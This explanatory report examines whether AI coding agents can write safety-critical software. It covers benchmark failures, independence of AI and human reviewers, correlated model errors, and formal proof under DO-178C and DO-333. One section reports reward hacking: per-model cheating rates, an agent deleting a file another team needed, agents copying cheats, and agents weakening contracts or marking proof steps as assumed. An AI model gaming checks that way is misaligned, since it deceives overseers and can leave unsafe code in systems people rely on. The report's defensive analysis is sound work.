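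The researchers recorded safety violations separately because a program can complete its task unsafely. GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety constraint in 65% of the hard motion-control cases that ran and in 32% of the hard workpiece-handling cases.

In one example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow but still within its specified range, the lift rises without the workpiece. The program should instead wait for a signal that the gripper is holding the workpiece. A reviewer could easily approve the program because every command is in the right order.

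GPT-5.5 had to write each program in a single attempt, without tools or feedback, so the 24.5% does not measure what a current agent could do. But the researchers also adapted four published methods that add automatic checks, such as compiling the program or proving properties of it, and none improved results consistently. One method generated a program that passed its checks but could never finish the task. The program required a receiving device to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go, but the device could not confirm this until the gripper had let go. The checks missed the problem because the method had also generated the properties to check the program against, and these included the same requirement.

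Together with the EmbedGym results, this suggests that more checking helps only if some of the feedback doesn't depend on the model's own interpretation of the task. A realistic simulation can provide such feedback, as can tests that someone else derived from the requirements.

### Which of the older failures remain?

Compilation failures have nearly disappeared. In 2025, 26 of CodeLlama's attempts at the two hardest driving functions did not compile, and some answers contained an explanation but no code. Coding-rule violations still occur, but they are among the easiest faults to handle because conventional tools can find many of them and an agent can usually fix them.

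The remaining failures concern the world outside the program. The division by zero of 2025 and the untried inputs of 2026 come from considering only normal conditions. The late lane change and the early lift come from a number the model chose without accounting for how the equipment behaves. Better models make these mistakes less often. A coding-standard checker would catch hardly any of them, so finding them still depends on requirements-based tests, realistic simulation and reviewers who know the equipment.

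### Has AI-written code reached approved products?

Most of RunSafe's respondents said they had deployed AI-generated code, but the survey's published results do not name the products. The closest named case in this report is a trial at AUMOVIO, a car electronics supplier. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine AUMOVIO developers used a coding assistant on active production projects for two weeks. The assistant could generate, edit or check code. The developers used the checking tool most, on their own code as well as the assistant's.

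The trial shows that AI tools have reached people who write production code for cars. It does not show that any AI-written function passed a safety assessment and was used in cars on the road. To show that, a company would have to disclose the product, the function's integrity level, which parts an agent wrote and how engineers checked them. None of the studies described here contains all of this information.

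This is only weak evidence that no such product exists. Usually only the company and the authority see certification plans and assessment reports, and none of the standards requires a public statement of who or what wrote the code. The same problem affects the search for medical clearances.

### Is human code any better?

As the carmakers' experts pointed out in 2025, it would be unfair to reject AI-written code because it contains faults, since engineers' code has similar ones. They recognised incorrect and insecure code as a problem with language models, but said engineers' code needed the same tests and reviews.

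Zinovyeva's team made one of the few direct comparisons of AI-written and engineer-written code. They had models write their own versions of 822 functions that AUMOVIO engineers had written before the assistant existed, then counted violations of simplified coding and architecture rules. The AI-written C code scored better than the engineers' code, but the engineers' C++ code scored better on the coding rules. The open model Qwen3-32B averaged 1.22 coding violations per C function when its prompt included the rules.

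The researchers rightly do not conclude that the model writes better C. Their checkers search the code's text for patterns and cannot trace how data moves through a program. The models also had the scoring rules, whereas the engineers had written their code for a real product under the company's full process. The comparison measures how closely code matches certain patterns, which is a poor guide to how many faults it contains.

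*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) applies the same analysis to AI-generated modules and engineers' reference modules. A checker reported MISRA violations in both, and in one case the overall results were similar but the violations were different. The sample is small, but it suggests that a fair comparison must measure which mistakes each makes as well as the overall results. If agents make different mistakes from engineers, checks developed around human mistakes may catch fewer of the agents' mistakes.

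An agent can introduce fewer faults than engineers do and still produce a program with more faults, if the usual checks miss a larger share of the agent's. Suppose engineers introduce 100 faults into a program and the checks catch 95% of them, leaving five. An agent writing the same program introduces only 60. Fifty are ordinary faults, and the checks again catch 95%, leaving 2.5 on average. The other ten are plausible misreadings of the requirements, and the checks catch only half, leaving five. The agent's finished program then contains 7.5 faults, compared with five in the engineers' program. With different numbers the agent's program could contain fewer faults than the engineers', but nobody has measured the real ones. Data on human-written code is missing too. Daniels found no public data on the defect rates of software developed to DO-178B's levels.

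### A study that could answer the question

A good study would start from the requirements of a real project, including their gaps. Researchers would randomly assign each function to engineers working without AI or to engineers directing an agent. Both sets of code would go through the reviews, analysis and tests required at the same integrity level, and the reviewers and testers would not know who had written what. A separate team would then search the code for remaining faults, using long simulations and further reviews. They would record how serious each fault was and why the earlier checks had missed it.

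The study would have to be large. Researchers would need to find about 25 faults in the better code and 50 in the worse to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in remaining faults at the usual 5% significance level. If the better code had one remaining fault per 10,000 lines, each group would have to write about 250,000 lines.

A cheaper study could count the faults that each check finds, which far outnumber those that survive. It would quickly show whether agents and engineers make different kinds of mistakes, and researchers could then plant faults of each kind to see how many the checks miss. Companies could also use the problem reports that DO-178C already requires. A company that marks which code an agent wrote could compare the problems in AI-written and human-written code over several years. It would have to allow for the difficulty of each function, because teams will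 probably give agents the easier ones first.

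## Can human or AI reviewers provide independent verification?

Running a second AI agent separately from the first does not make it independent. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them, so an AI reviewer catches fewer of an AI author's errors than its general accuracy suggests. Engineers are more likely than a second AI agent to read a requirement differently from the first, but they review slowly, get tired and tend to trust code that looks right.

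### What the standards mean by independence

In DO-178C, independence depends only on who does the work. For example, whoever writes tests based on low-level requirements must not have written the code under test. A tool may replace the reviewer if its check is equivalent.

The number of DO-178C objectives that require independence rises from 5 at Level D to 33 at Level A. Those at Levels C and D concern quality assurance, so an engineer may check their own Level C code. From Level B up, someone else must check that the code complies with its low-level requirements. EASA's September 2026 statement exempts AI tools from qualification if their output is "fully and independently verified", with no exception for Level C. Read literally, it requires independent verification of AI-written code at Level C, which DO-178C does not require for code written by an engineer.

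IEC 61508 grades independence most explicitly for the functional safety assessment, in which an assessor judges whether the system is safe enough.

| SIL | Least independence allowed for the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person with no responsibility for the work |
| 2 | An independent person or, in harder cases, an independent department |
| 3 | An independent department or, in harder cases, an independent organisation |
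| 4 | An independent organisation |

The harder cases include those with complex designs, new technology or developers who have little experience of similar systems. An assessor might reasonably count a company's first project with a coding agent as one of them.

These rules exist because authors seldom notice their own misreadings. In the earlier example, an alarm must sound if oil pressure stays low for five seconds. An engineer who took this to mean five seconds in total since take-off will read the code with the same idea in mind and approve it. A colleague reading the requirement for the first time will probably see the mistake.

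Having one agent review another's code does not meet the current definition of independence. An agent is not a person, so the second agent counts as a tool, and a team that relies on its output without checking that output must qualify the tool. But if a second agent did catch the first one's errors, there would be a good case for changing the rule.

### What a shared misreading costs

Suppose an author misreads 1% of 10,000 requirements, making 100 errors, and a checker typically misses 5% of errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the author's mistakes, five errors remain, or 0.05% of the requirements. If the checker misreads many of the same requirements and so misses 60% of the author's errors, 60 remain, or 0.6%. That is twelve times as many, although the checker may have performed equally well in a general test.

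Even a little sharing does a lot of damage. Let s be the share of the author's errors that the checker always repeats, and suppose it misses 5% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then

s + (1 − s) × 0.05.

With s at 10%, the checker misses 14.5% of the errors, nearly three times as many as an independent checker would. Adding a second checker of the same kind lowers this to about 10.2%, and adding more can never bring it below 10%. A company should therefore test an AI reviewer on the errors its own coding agent makes, because a score on errors planted by someone else could be far too high.

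### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence in software is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It examined N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority result. Airbus already used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The method works best if the versions fail independently, and the experiment tested whether they do.

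Researchers gave one specification to 27 students at two universities and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

The programs were individually reliable, with an average failure rate of about 0.07%, and six never failed. If they had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the inputs eight programs failed at once.

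About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Students from different universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed the experiment. Knight and Leveson concluded that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but not by as much as the theory of independent failures predicts.

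At the failure rates that aviation requires, a company could not measure whether its own two versions fail independently, according to Butler and Finelli in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Joint failures would be so rare that observing them would take as long as the impossible tests described at the start of this report.

### The same experiment with coding agents

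In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

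That is 3.7 times the prediction, compared with ten times for the students, but this doesn't show that agents are more independent than people, because the count ignores how many programs failed on each input. The voting results are more informative. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a majority vote of three failed 131 times, or two-thirds fewer. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed about 0.3 times on average.

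A two-thirds reduction is still worth having when extra versions cost so little, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. For a safety case, a company would still need to know which kind of trio it has, and it has no trusted version to compare against on a million inputs.

Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from the specification, but Ron and colleagues traced most of the agents' faults to hard or ambiguous parts of the same specification. If Ron and colleagues are right, a clearer specification would help more than a third agent. It would not prevent every shared fault, because models also share faults on well-specified problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems, which have precise specifications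 and one correct behaviour. A vote of five programs raised the average chance of a fully correct result from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

### How separate can two agents be?

A team can separate an author agent from a reviewer agent in several ways, and some of them achieve much more than others.

| Separation | What the reviewer no longer shares | What the evidence suggests |
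|---|---|---|
| New session, same model | The author's conversation and stated reasons | Versions from one model gained less than 30% of what independence would give |
| Different prompt | The wording of the task | Much less effect than changing the model |
| Different model | The same weights | With models mixed, votes of three or five gained 43% to 44% |
| Different vendor | The same developer and, usually, the same base model | Shared failures persist across vendors |

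The first three rows draw on Nogueira and colleagues, and the last on Ron and colleagues. A new session is still worthwhile because it takes no real effort and stops the reviewer from just accepting the author's explanation. But it doesn't change how the model tends to interpret what it reads.

These two studies compared authors with authors. A reviewer has an easier job in one respect, since it can see the code and may notice something odd in it. Studies of AI judges, which mark other systems' answers, come closer to review. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. That sounds low, but a standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth gives

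10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

At the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found the same pattern a year earlier, with errors overlapping most among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Better models make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be ones that other good models also make.

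Changing the type of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision-making models, and the language models repeated nearly all the errors that one of the specialised models had made confidently. By contrast, a static analyser or proof checker doesn't interpret English, so it can't share a misreading of a requirement, but it also can't detect one.

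### AI reviewers of safety arguments

Reviewers also have to judge the assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about safety to the evidence for them. Some cases run to hundreds of pages, which makes automatic review attractive. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned accepted review criteria into formal rules, put them into prompts and had four models review cases from health care, cars and computing. The models found real weaknesses, but they also reported some that did not exist and made comments too general to act on. The researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

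Those models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and current ones would probably invent less. The study did not establish how often a model overlooks a gap in an argument that another model wrote, which matters more for independence. For safety-critical code, the equivalent figure is the share of an agent's misreadings that a second agent misses. None of the studies described here measured it, and the 60% in the example above is an assumption.

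### What can human reviewers manage?

A human reviewer differs more from the agent that wrote the code than another agent would, but reading code carefully takes time. In 2006 Jason Cohen of SmartBear, a company that sells review tools, analysed about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. Reviewers who read faster than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects than average, and Cohen advised reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. At 400 lines an hour for four productive hours a day, one person reads 1,600 lines. An agent that writes 10,000 lines a day would therefore need more than six reviewers.

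Few companies will hire enough reviewers to keep pace with an AI coding agent. Some will have their reviewers read faster, and others will have them read only a sample. Reviewers who read a random tenth of the code and catch 95% of the errors in it will find only about 9.5% of the total. The other option is to slow the agent to the reviewers' pace, which gives up much of the benefit of using it but lets them review all the code carefully.

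Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors as agents become more accurate. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading code is different from searching images, but a reviewer whose agent is right 99% of the time faces the same monotony.

Reviewers can also trust AI-written code too much. In a 2022 Stanford experiment, Neil Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was an early one and many participants were students, but the result suggests that plausible answers make people less careful. One easy precaution is to have the reviewer read the requirement and write down what the code should do before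 opening the code or the agent's explanation of it.

Human judgements also vary a good deal. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined how two safety experts had rated AI-written challenges to two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for a protection system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The experts scored how well each challenge stated what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. On the reasons given in the cruise control case, the experts agreed on 42 of 75 challenges, about as often as expected by chance.

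Rohlinger and colleagues took this low agreement as a reason to automate the ratings, and trained a classifier on the cases where the experts agreed. But that classifier learns to predict the experts' consensus, which may be wrong. Human review still has value, but low agreement means that one engineer's signature is weaker evidence than it looks, and that a second engineer may well notice different things.

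### Must a person understand every line?

Some practitioners hold that a person must understand all the code. StarFish Medical, for instance, would discard working code that its developer can't explain. Tests check the behaviour someone thought of, so a person reading the code may be the only one to notice behaviour nobody asked for, such as the cabin warning's default of 8,000 feet. Someone will also have to modify the program in ten years or explain it to accident investigators. An engineer who never understood the code would have to ask an AI agent for help with either task, and the agent's answer would need checking too.

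Others would have people review requirements, hazards and test oracles instead of code. Rushby traced essentially all known flight software failures to bad requirements, so people reading code are looking where the fewest fatal errors have been. A single requirement, like the one for the thrust reversers, is also easier to check than the code that implements it. On this view, if people must read all the code, they will sign off on code they don't understand once there is enough of it.

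The disagreement is mostly about whether tools can find unrequested behaviour without a person reading the code. At present they can find only some of it. Structural coverage, for instance, doesn't reveal a wrong constant on a line that the tests execute. Rushby's evidence also comes from an industry whose engineers did read the code, so it can't show what would happen if they stopped.

The second view is more persuasive about where to put additional effort. If an agent saves a thousand hours of programming, the company should probably spend many of those hours on hazards and expected results. The team should still do the code review that DO-178C requires, and it can keep the review manageable by limiting how much code it accepts from the agent each day.

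### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

Independence also protects against an author with an incentive to pass the check. Engineers who delete a failing test put their careers at risk, a deterrent that doesn't apply to an agent. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies an automatic check without doing the task. NIST, the US standards institute, describes one form, solution contamination, in which an agent solves a test problem using information it was not supposed to have. In a software project, an agent might find the acceptance tests in a shared folder and write code that returns the expected answers.

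Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, gives cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one case, an agent that had to make room in a shared build cache removed a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed.

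| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact ranking means little because the uncertainty is large. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too big for chance to explain, so the choice of model matters. Even the best rate, 0.8%, is not negligible on a long project, since an agent that kept cheating at that rate would do so about eight times in a thousand tasks. Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

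Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more often, and the most common method shifted from searching the web to probing the test system.

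Agents also copy cheats from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which encourages cheating and probably explains why these rates are so much higher than Gray Swan's for the best models. The practical lesson for teams running several agents is to keep rejected work out of the agents' shared workspace and to give a reviewing agent its own workspace.

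### Keeping the checks out of the author's reach

The usual remedy, which predates AI, is to prevent whoever writes the code from changing the checks that determine whether it passes. A team can enforce DO-178C's change control with file permissions instead of relying on instructions to the agent.

| Item | What the coding agent can do | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved requirements | Read them and propose changes | An engineer, through change control |
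| Tests for use during development | Read and run them | The engineer responsible for testing |
| Final acceptance tests | Nothing | The engineer responsible for testing |
| Test machine and its settings | Submit code | An administrator |
| Test results | Read them | Only the test tool |

Withholding the final tests matters because an agent that can read a test can write code that recognises its inputs, even if it can't edit the file. Each reported failure reveals something about the hidden test, so the protection weakens with repeated attempts. After many attempts, the team should replace the inputs or report only which requirement failed.

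Some tests will be wrong, so the agent also needs to be able to stop and report to an engineer when it finds that an expected result contradicts the requirement. Otherwise, it can finish the task only by writing code that passes the faulty test.

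## Can formal proof replace trust in the author of the code?

A formal proof can largely replace trust in whoever wrote the code, but only for properties that someone has stated precisely, and only if the proof's assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the rest of the system hold. AI agents can now do much of the proving, but people still have the harder job of deciding what to prove.

### Why the author matters less

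A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input the specification allows. Finding a proof can take great skill, but checking one is mechanical, so a fairly simple program can do it. If the checker works, code that lacks the property cannot pass. An unreliable agent will need more attempts, but its code, once it passes, is as trustworthy as code from a reliable one.

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) applies this argument to language models. Kleppmann writes that it does not matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the agent try again. He would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handcrafted code. Relying on the checker also avoids the main obstacle to qualifying an agent as a tool, because nobody has to estimate the agent's error rate from tens of thousands of sample functions.

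How much software a team has to trust depends on the kind of proof tool. In proof assistants such as Rocq, Lean and Isabelle, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a complete proof. Dafny and SPARK are closer to ordinary programming languages. They translate the code and its specification into logical formulas for an automatic solver to check. This saves the author a lot of work, but the translator and the solver are much larger programs than a kernel, and a bug in either could cause the tool to accept a false result. Kleppmann's argument therefore fits proof assistants best.

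### A contract and what the verifier checks

Suppose a shutdown system must stop a chemical reactor when the highest reading from its temperature sensors goes above a limit. This Dafny code finds the highest reading:

```dafny
method Highest(t: array<int>) returns (max: int)
  requires t.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < t.Length ==> t[k] <= max
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < t.Length && t[k] == max
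{
  max := t[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < t.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= t.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> t[k] <= max
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && t[k] == max
  {
    if t[i] > max { max := t[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must be true whenever the program calls the function. Here, there must be at least one reading. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must be true when the function finishes. Here, no reading can be higher than `max`, and `max` must be one of the readings. The precondition and postconditions together form the function's contract. The `invariant` lines are loop invariants, which must be true before and after every pass through the loop. They apply the same two conditions as the postconditions to the readings examined so far.

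Dafny first shows that the invariants hold when the loop starts, with only one reading examined. It then shows that if they hold before a pass, they also hold after it. When the loop ends, the function has examined every reading, so the postconditions follow. Dafny also proves that the function never reads outside the array and that the loop always ends. Unlike a test, which covers only the readings someone tried, the proof covers any number of sensors and any readings. If an agent had typed `<` instead of `>` in the comparison, the proof would fail.

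Loop invariants used to be a serious obstacle to formal proof. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that such annotations require a knowledge of logic that most developers lack. An agent can now write them, and nobody has to trust the agent, because a wrong invariant makes the proof fail. The contract needs more care, since a proof can succeed with a wrong postcondition and the function will then do the wrong thing.

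### What credit does DO-333 allow?

RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, lets a team use proof for a few of DO-178C's verification objectives or as the main evidence for many of them.

| Evidence under DO-178C | Can proof replace it? |
|---|---|
| Review of source code against the low-level requirements | Yes, where the team has written those requirements formally |
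| Checks that source code is accurate and consistent | Yes, for errors such as overflow and division by zero |
| Tests of the program against the low-level requirements | Yes, if the team shows that the compiled program keeps the proved properties |
| Structural coverage of those tests | Yes, but the team must meet substitute objectives |
| Tests on the target computer | No |

Structural coverage measures what the tests executed, so it can't be used to assess a proof. The substitute objectives require the team to show that the proof covers every case of each requirement, and that the requirements specify an output for every possible input. They also require it to look for unintended data flows and for code that serves no requirement. The check on inputs would be useful for code written by agents. In the earlier cabin altitude example, it would show that no requirement covered a failed sensor,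 the case in which the agent had added its unsafe default.

A team that proves some functions and tests others may still have to measure coverage. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a briefing on the draft, explains that conventional structural coverage applies if a team uses any testing to show that the executable code complies with its requirements and traces to them. It adds that some testing is always necessary, even with the most comprehensive proof. For example, only tests on the real computer can show that the program reads the right sensor and that interrupts arrive when its designers expected.

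According to the same briefing, the formal model must be a conservative representation of the item it stands for. The model may include behaviour that the program never shows, but it must include everything the program can do. Otherwise the program might fail in a way that the proof does not cover.

DO-333 has no rule about who writes a proof, so an agent may do it. If the team relied on the verifier's results, it would have to qualify the verifier as a checking tool, but lack of experience with DO-333 may be a bigger obstacle. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems calls the lack of general consensus on how to apply DO-333 a major roadblock, though a detailed process now exists for SPARK. NASA saw a similar need for guidance in 2012 and paid Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce the worked examples in its *DO-333 Case Studies*.

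### How much can agents prove?

Until recently, language models were poor at proving code correct. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite one benchmark, CLEVER, on which models solved about one of 161 problems, each requiring both a program and its proof in Lean. On another, success fell by 92% when the proof had to cover several functions working together. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, reported that it could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed a person as "project manager".

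Those results are now out of date. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a software proof that took four person-weeks in July 2025, and the company would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of it. But Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line and nobody disputes what it means, which is seldom true of the requirements for a shutdown system.

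Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest test on existing software, a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem. It covered 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. The researchers turned the expected result of each fuzz test into a property to prove: for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved this for 239 test programs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

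OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. No person could review that much proof, but nobody needs to if the proof checker's kernel is sound. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used libexpat library.

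The project shows that cost need no longer rule out proof, but it mostly proved that programs don't crash, a property that can be specified without knowing what a program is for. The infusion pump's faulty dose check, described earlier, would pass such a proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) similarly explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

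Two smaller parts of the work went further. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. Both tasks had an unusually clear specification to prove the code against, which new control software seldom has.

### FORGE: proofs for control software

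FORGE, which Wei and colleagues released in June 2026, is closer to the work that safety standards cover. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in Java, using only program structures that FORGE can analyse. FORGE then extracts formal models from the code and passes them to three verifiers:

- Dafny checks that each change of operating mode satisfies its contract.
- FDR4 searches the controller's possible behaviour for states in which it accepts no further event, and for endless internal cycles.
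- Isabelle checks that every mode has an operation it can perform and that stated invariants always hold.

When a verifier rejects a model, FORGE traces the failure to the Java code and writes a prompt that explains what to fix. The agent edits the code and the checks run again. Wei and colleagues ran this full loop five times on each of three published robot designs, and compared it with ten single attempts that got no feedback.

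| System | Requirements | Lines of Java | Single attempts that compiled | Single attempts verified | Runs verified with feedback | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRanger, a small ground robot | 23 | 221 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 |
| Last Response Engine, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Chemical Detector, a robot that looks for gas leaks | 81 | 618 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 to 3 |

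All 15 runs with feedback ended in fully verified models, compared with none of the 30 single attempts. This contrast exaggerates the benefit of feedback. None of the ten single attempts at the Chemical Detector compiled, but the first drafts in its five feedback runs all did, so the two experiments seem to have started from different conditions. All ten single attempts at SRanger contained the same clash between the name "clock" and a reserved word, a fault that poses little danger.

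In a more convincing experiment, Wei and colleagues repeated the 15 feedback runs but showed the agent only errors from compiling the code and extracting the models. In every run, at least one verifier rejected the final version, so the agent needed the verifiers' feedback to pass.

The proofs from the 15 successful runs concern models extracted from the Java, and nobody has shown that these models always behave as the Java does. DO-333 would require evidence that they do. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe the output as evidence for an assurance engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined".

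FORGE also generates Dafny's contracts from the agent's Java code, so the proofs can show that the controller is consistent with itself without showing that it meets the requirements. Suppose the robot is required to turn 50 centimetres from an obstacle and the agent writes 5. The contract would probably contain 5 as well, and the proof would succeed. FORGE checks that each requirement is linked to some code, but according to the paper, this finds missing implementations and not incorrect ones. The researchers wrote the structured requirements themselves, although the robot designs came from elsewhere. A company would have to write its own structured requirements before the loop could start.

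### AdaCore's GNAT Foundry

SPARK, a subset of Ada with built-in contracts, avoids the problem of extracted models because its verifier analyses the source code that the team will compile. AdaCore, its vendor, announced GNAT Foundry in November 2026. According to the company's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, the product combines AI code generation with SPARK proof and requirements traceability, and "proves every line".

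This is a vendor's account, and the slogan is hard to interpret because a proof establishes specific properties of the code, not the correctness of each line. A team can use SPARK to prove only that a program has no run-time errors, or that it meets a detailed contract for each function. The first proof is much easier, but it would miss the pump's dose error. A buyer should ask which properties the tool proved and who wrote them.

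### A proved function that is still unsafe

`Highest` meets its contract for every possible array, but it could still let the reactor overheat. Suppose the cable to the sensors fails while the reactor is at 300 degrees, and the array keeps the last readings it received. The temperature rises to 500 degrees, but `Highest` still returns 300, so the system never shuts the reactor down. The proof remains valid because 300 is the highest number in the array.

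The hazard depends on the temperature in the vessel, but the contract describes only the numbers in the array. To cover the hazard, the specification would have to include the time of each reading and require a shutdown when the readings are too old. More proving would not reveal this omission, but a hazard analysis that considered a lost signal would, as would a test with the cable unplugged.

### Weak specifications and agents that write their own

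A specification can also be correct but too weak. Without the first `ensures` line, a function that always returned the first sensor's reading would pass, and the system would ignore a hot spot near any other sensor. A precondition that can never be true is worse, because the verifier will then accept any function. Wei and colleagues had a similar problem with FORGE's original templates, which generated some conditions that were always true, so the first draft would have counted as a success. They strengthened the templates and added an automatic check for empty proofs.

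Teams can look for weak contracts by deliberately introducing errors into the code, as in mutation testing. If the proof still succeeds after someone changes `>` to `<`, the contract is too weak. This method does not find hazards that nobody thought of, since neither the code nor the contract refers to them.

If the same agent writes the specification and the code, one misreading can affect both. In the thrust reverser example, an agent that thought either landing-gear sensor was enough would put "or" in both the contract and the code, and the proof would succeed. One of the factory programs described earlier passed its checks for this reason. A second agent might share the misreading, so an engineer should approve the contract before the agent writes the code.

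An agent that can't finish a proof can also easily cheat. It might weaken a postcondition or, in Dafny and most similar tools, mark a statement as assumed, which makes the verifier accept it without proof. The team can guard against this by keeping the contracts in files that the agent cannot edit and using a script to search for assumptions.

### What the proof takes for granted

Every proof uses a simplified model of the machine. Dafny's `int` has no maximum, but a small controller may store temperatures in hundredths of a degree as 16-bit numbers with a maximum of 32,767. A reading of 400 degrees, or 40,000 hundredths, would not fit. Anthropic's proofs assume a program with a single thread and a fixed memory budget. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamically linked libraries and faulty hardware among the risks these proofs leave out. Even expert proofs can contain a false assumption. Kang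 and colleagues found a bug in a proved part of the CompCert compiler that had gone undetected because the proof relied on an invalid axiom.

**Timing.** Dafny proves that the loop in `Highest` ends, but not that it ends within 10 milliseconds. Separate tools can calculate safe limits on running time and stack memory for a particular processor. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, another vendor's page, names two such tools, aiT and StackAnalyzer, and says they come with information about qualification. The team still has to measure the complete system, because a slow sensor or network can delay the response even when the code is fast.

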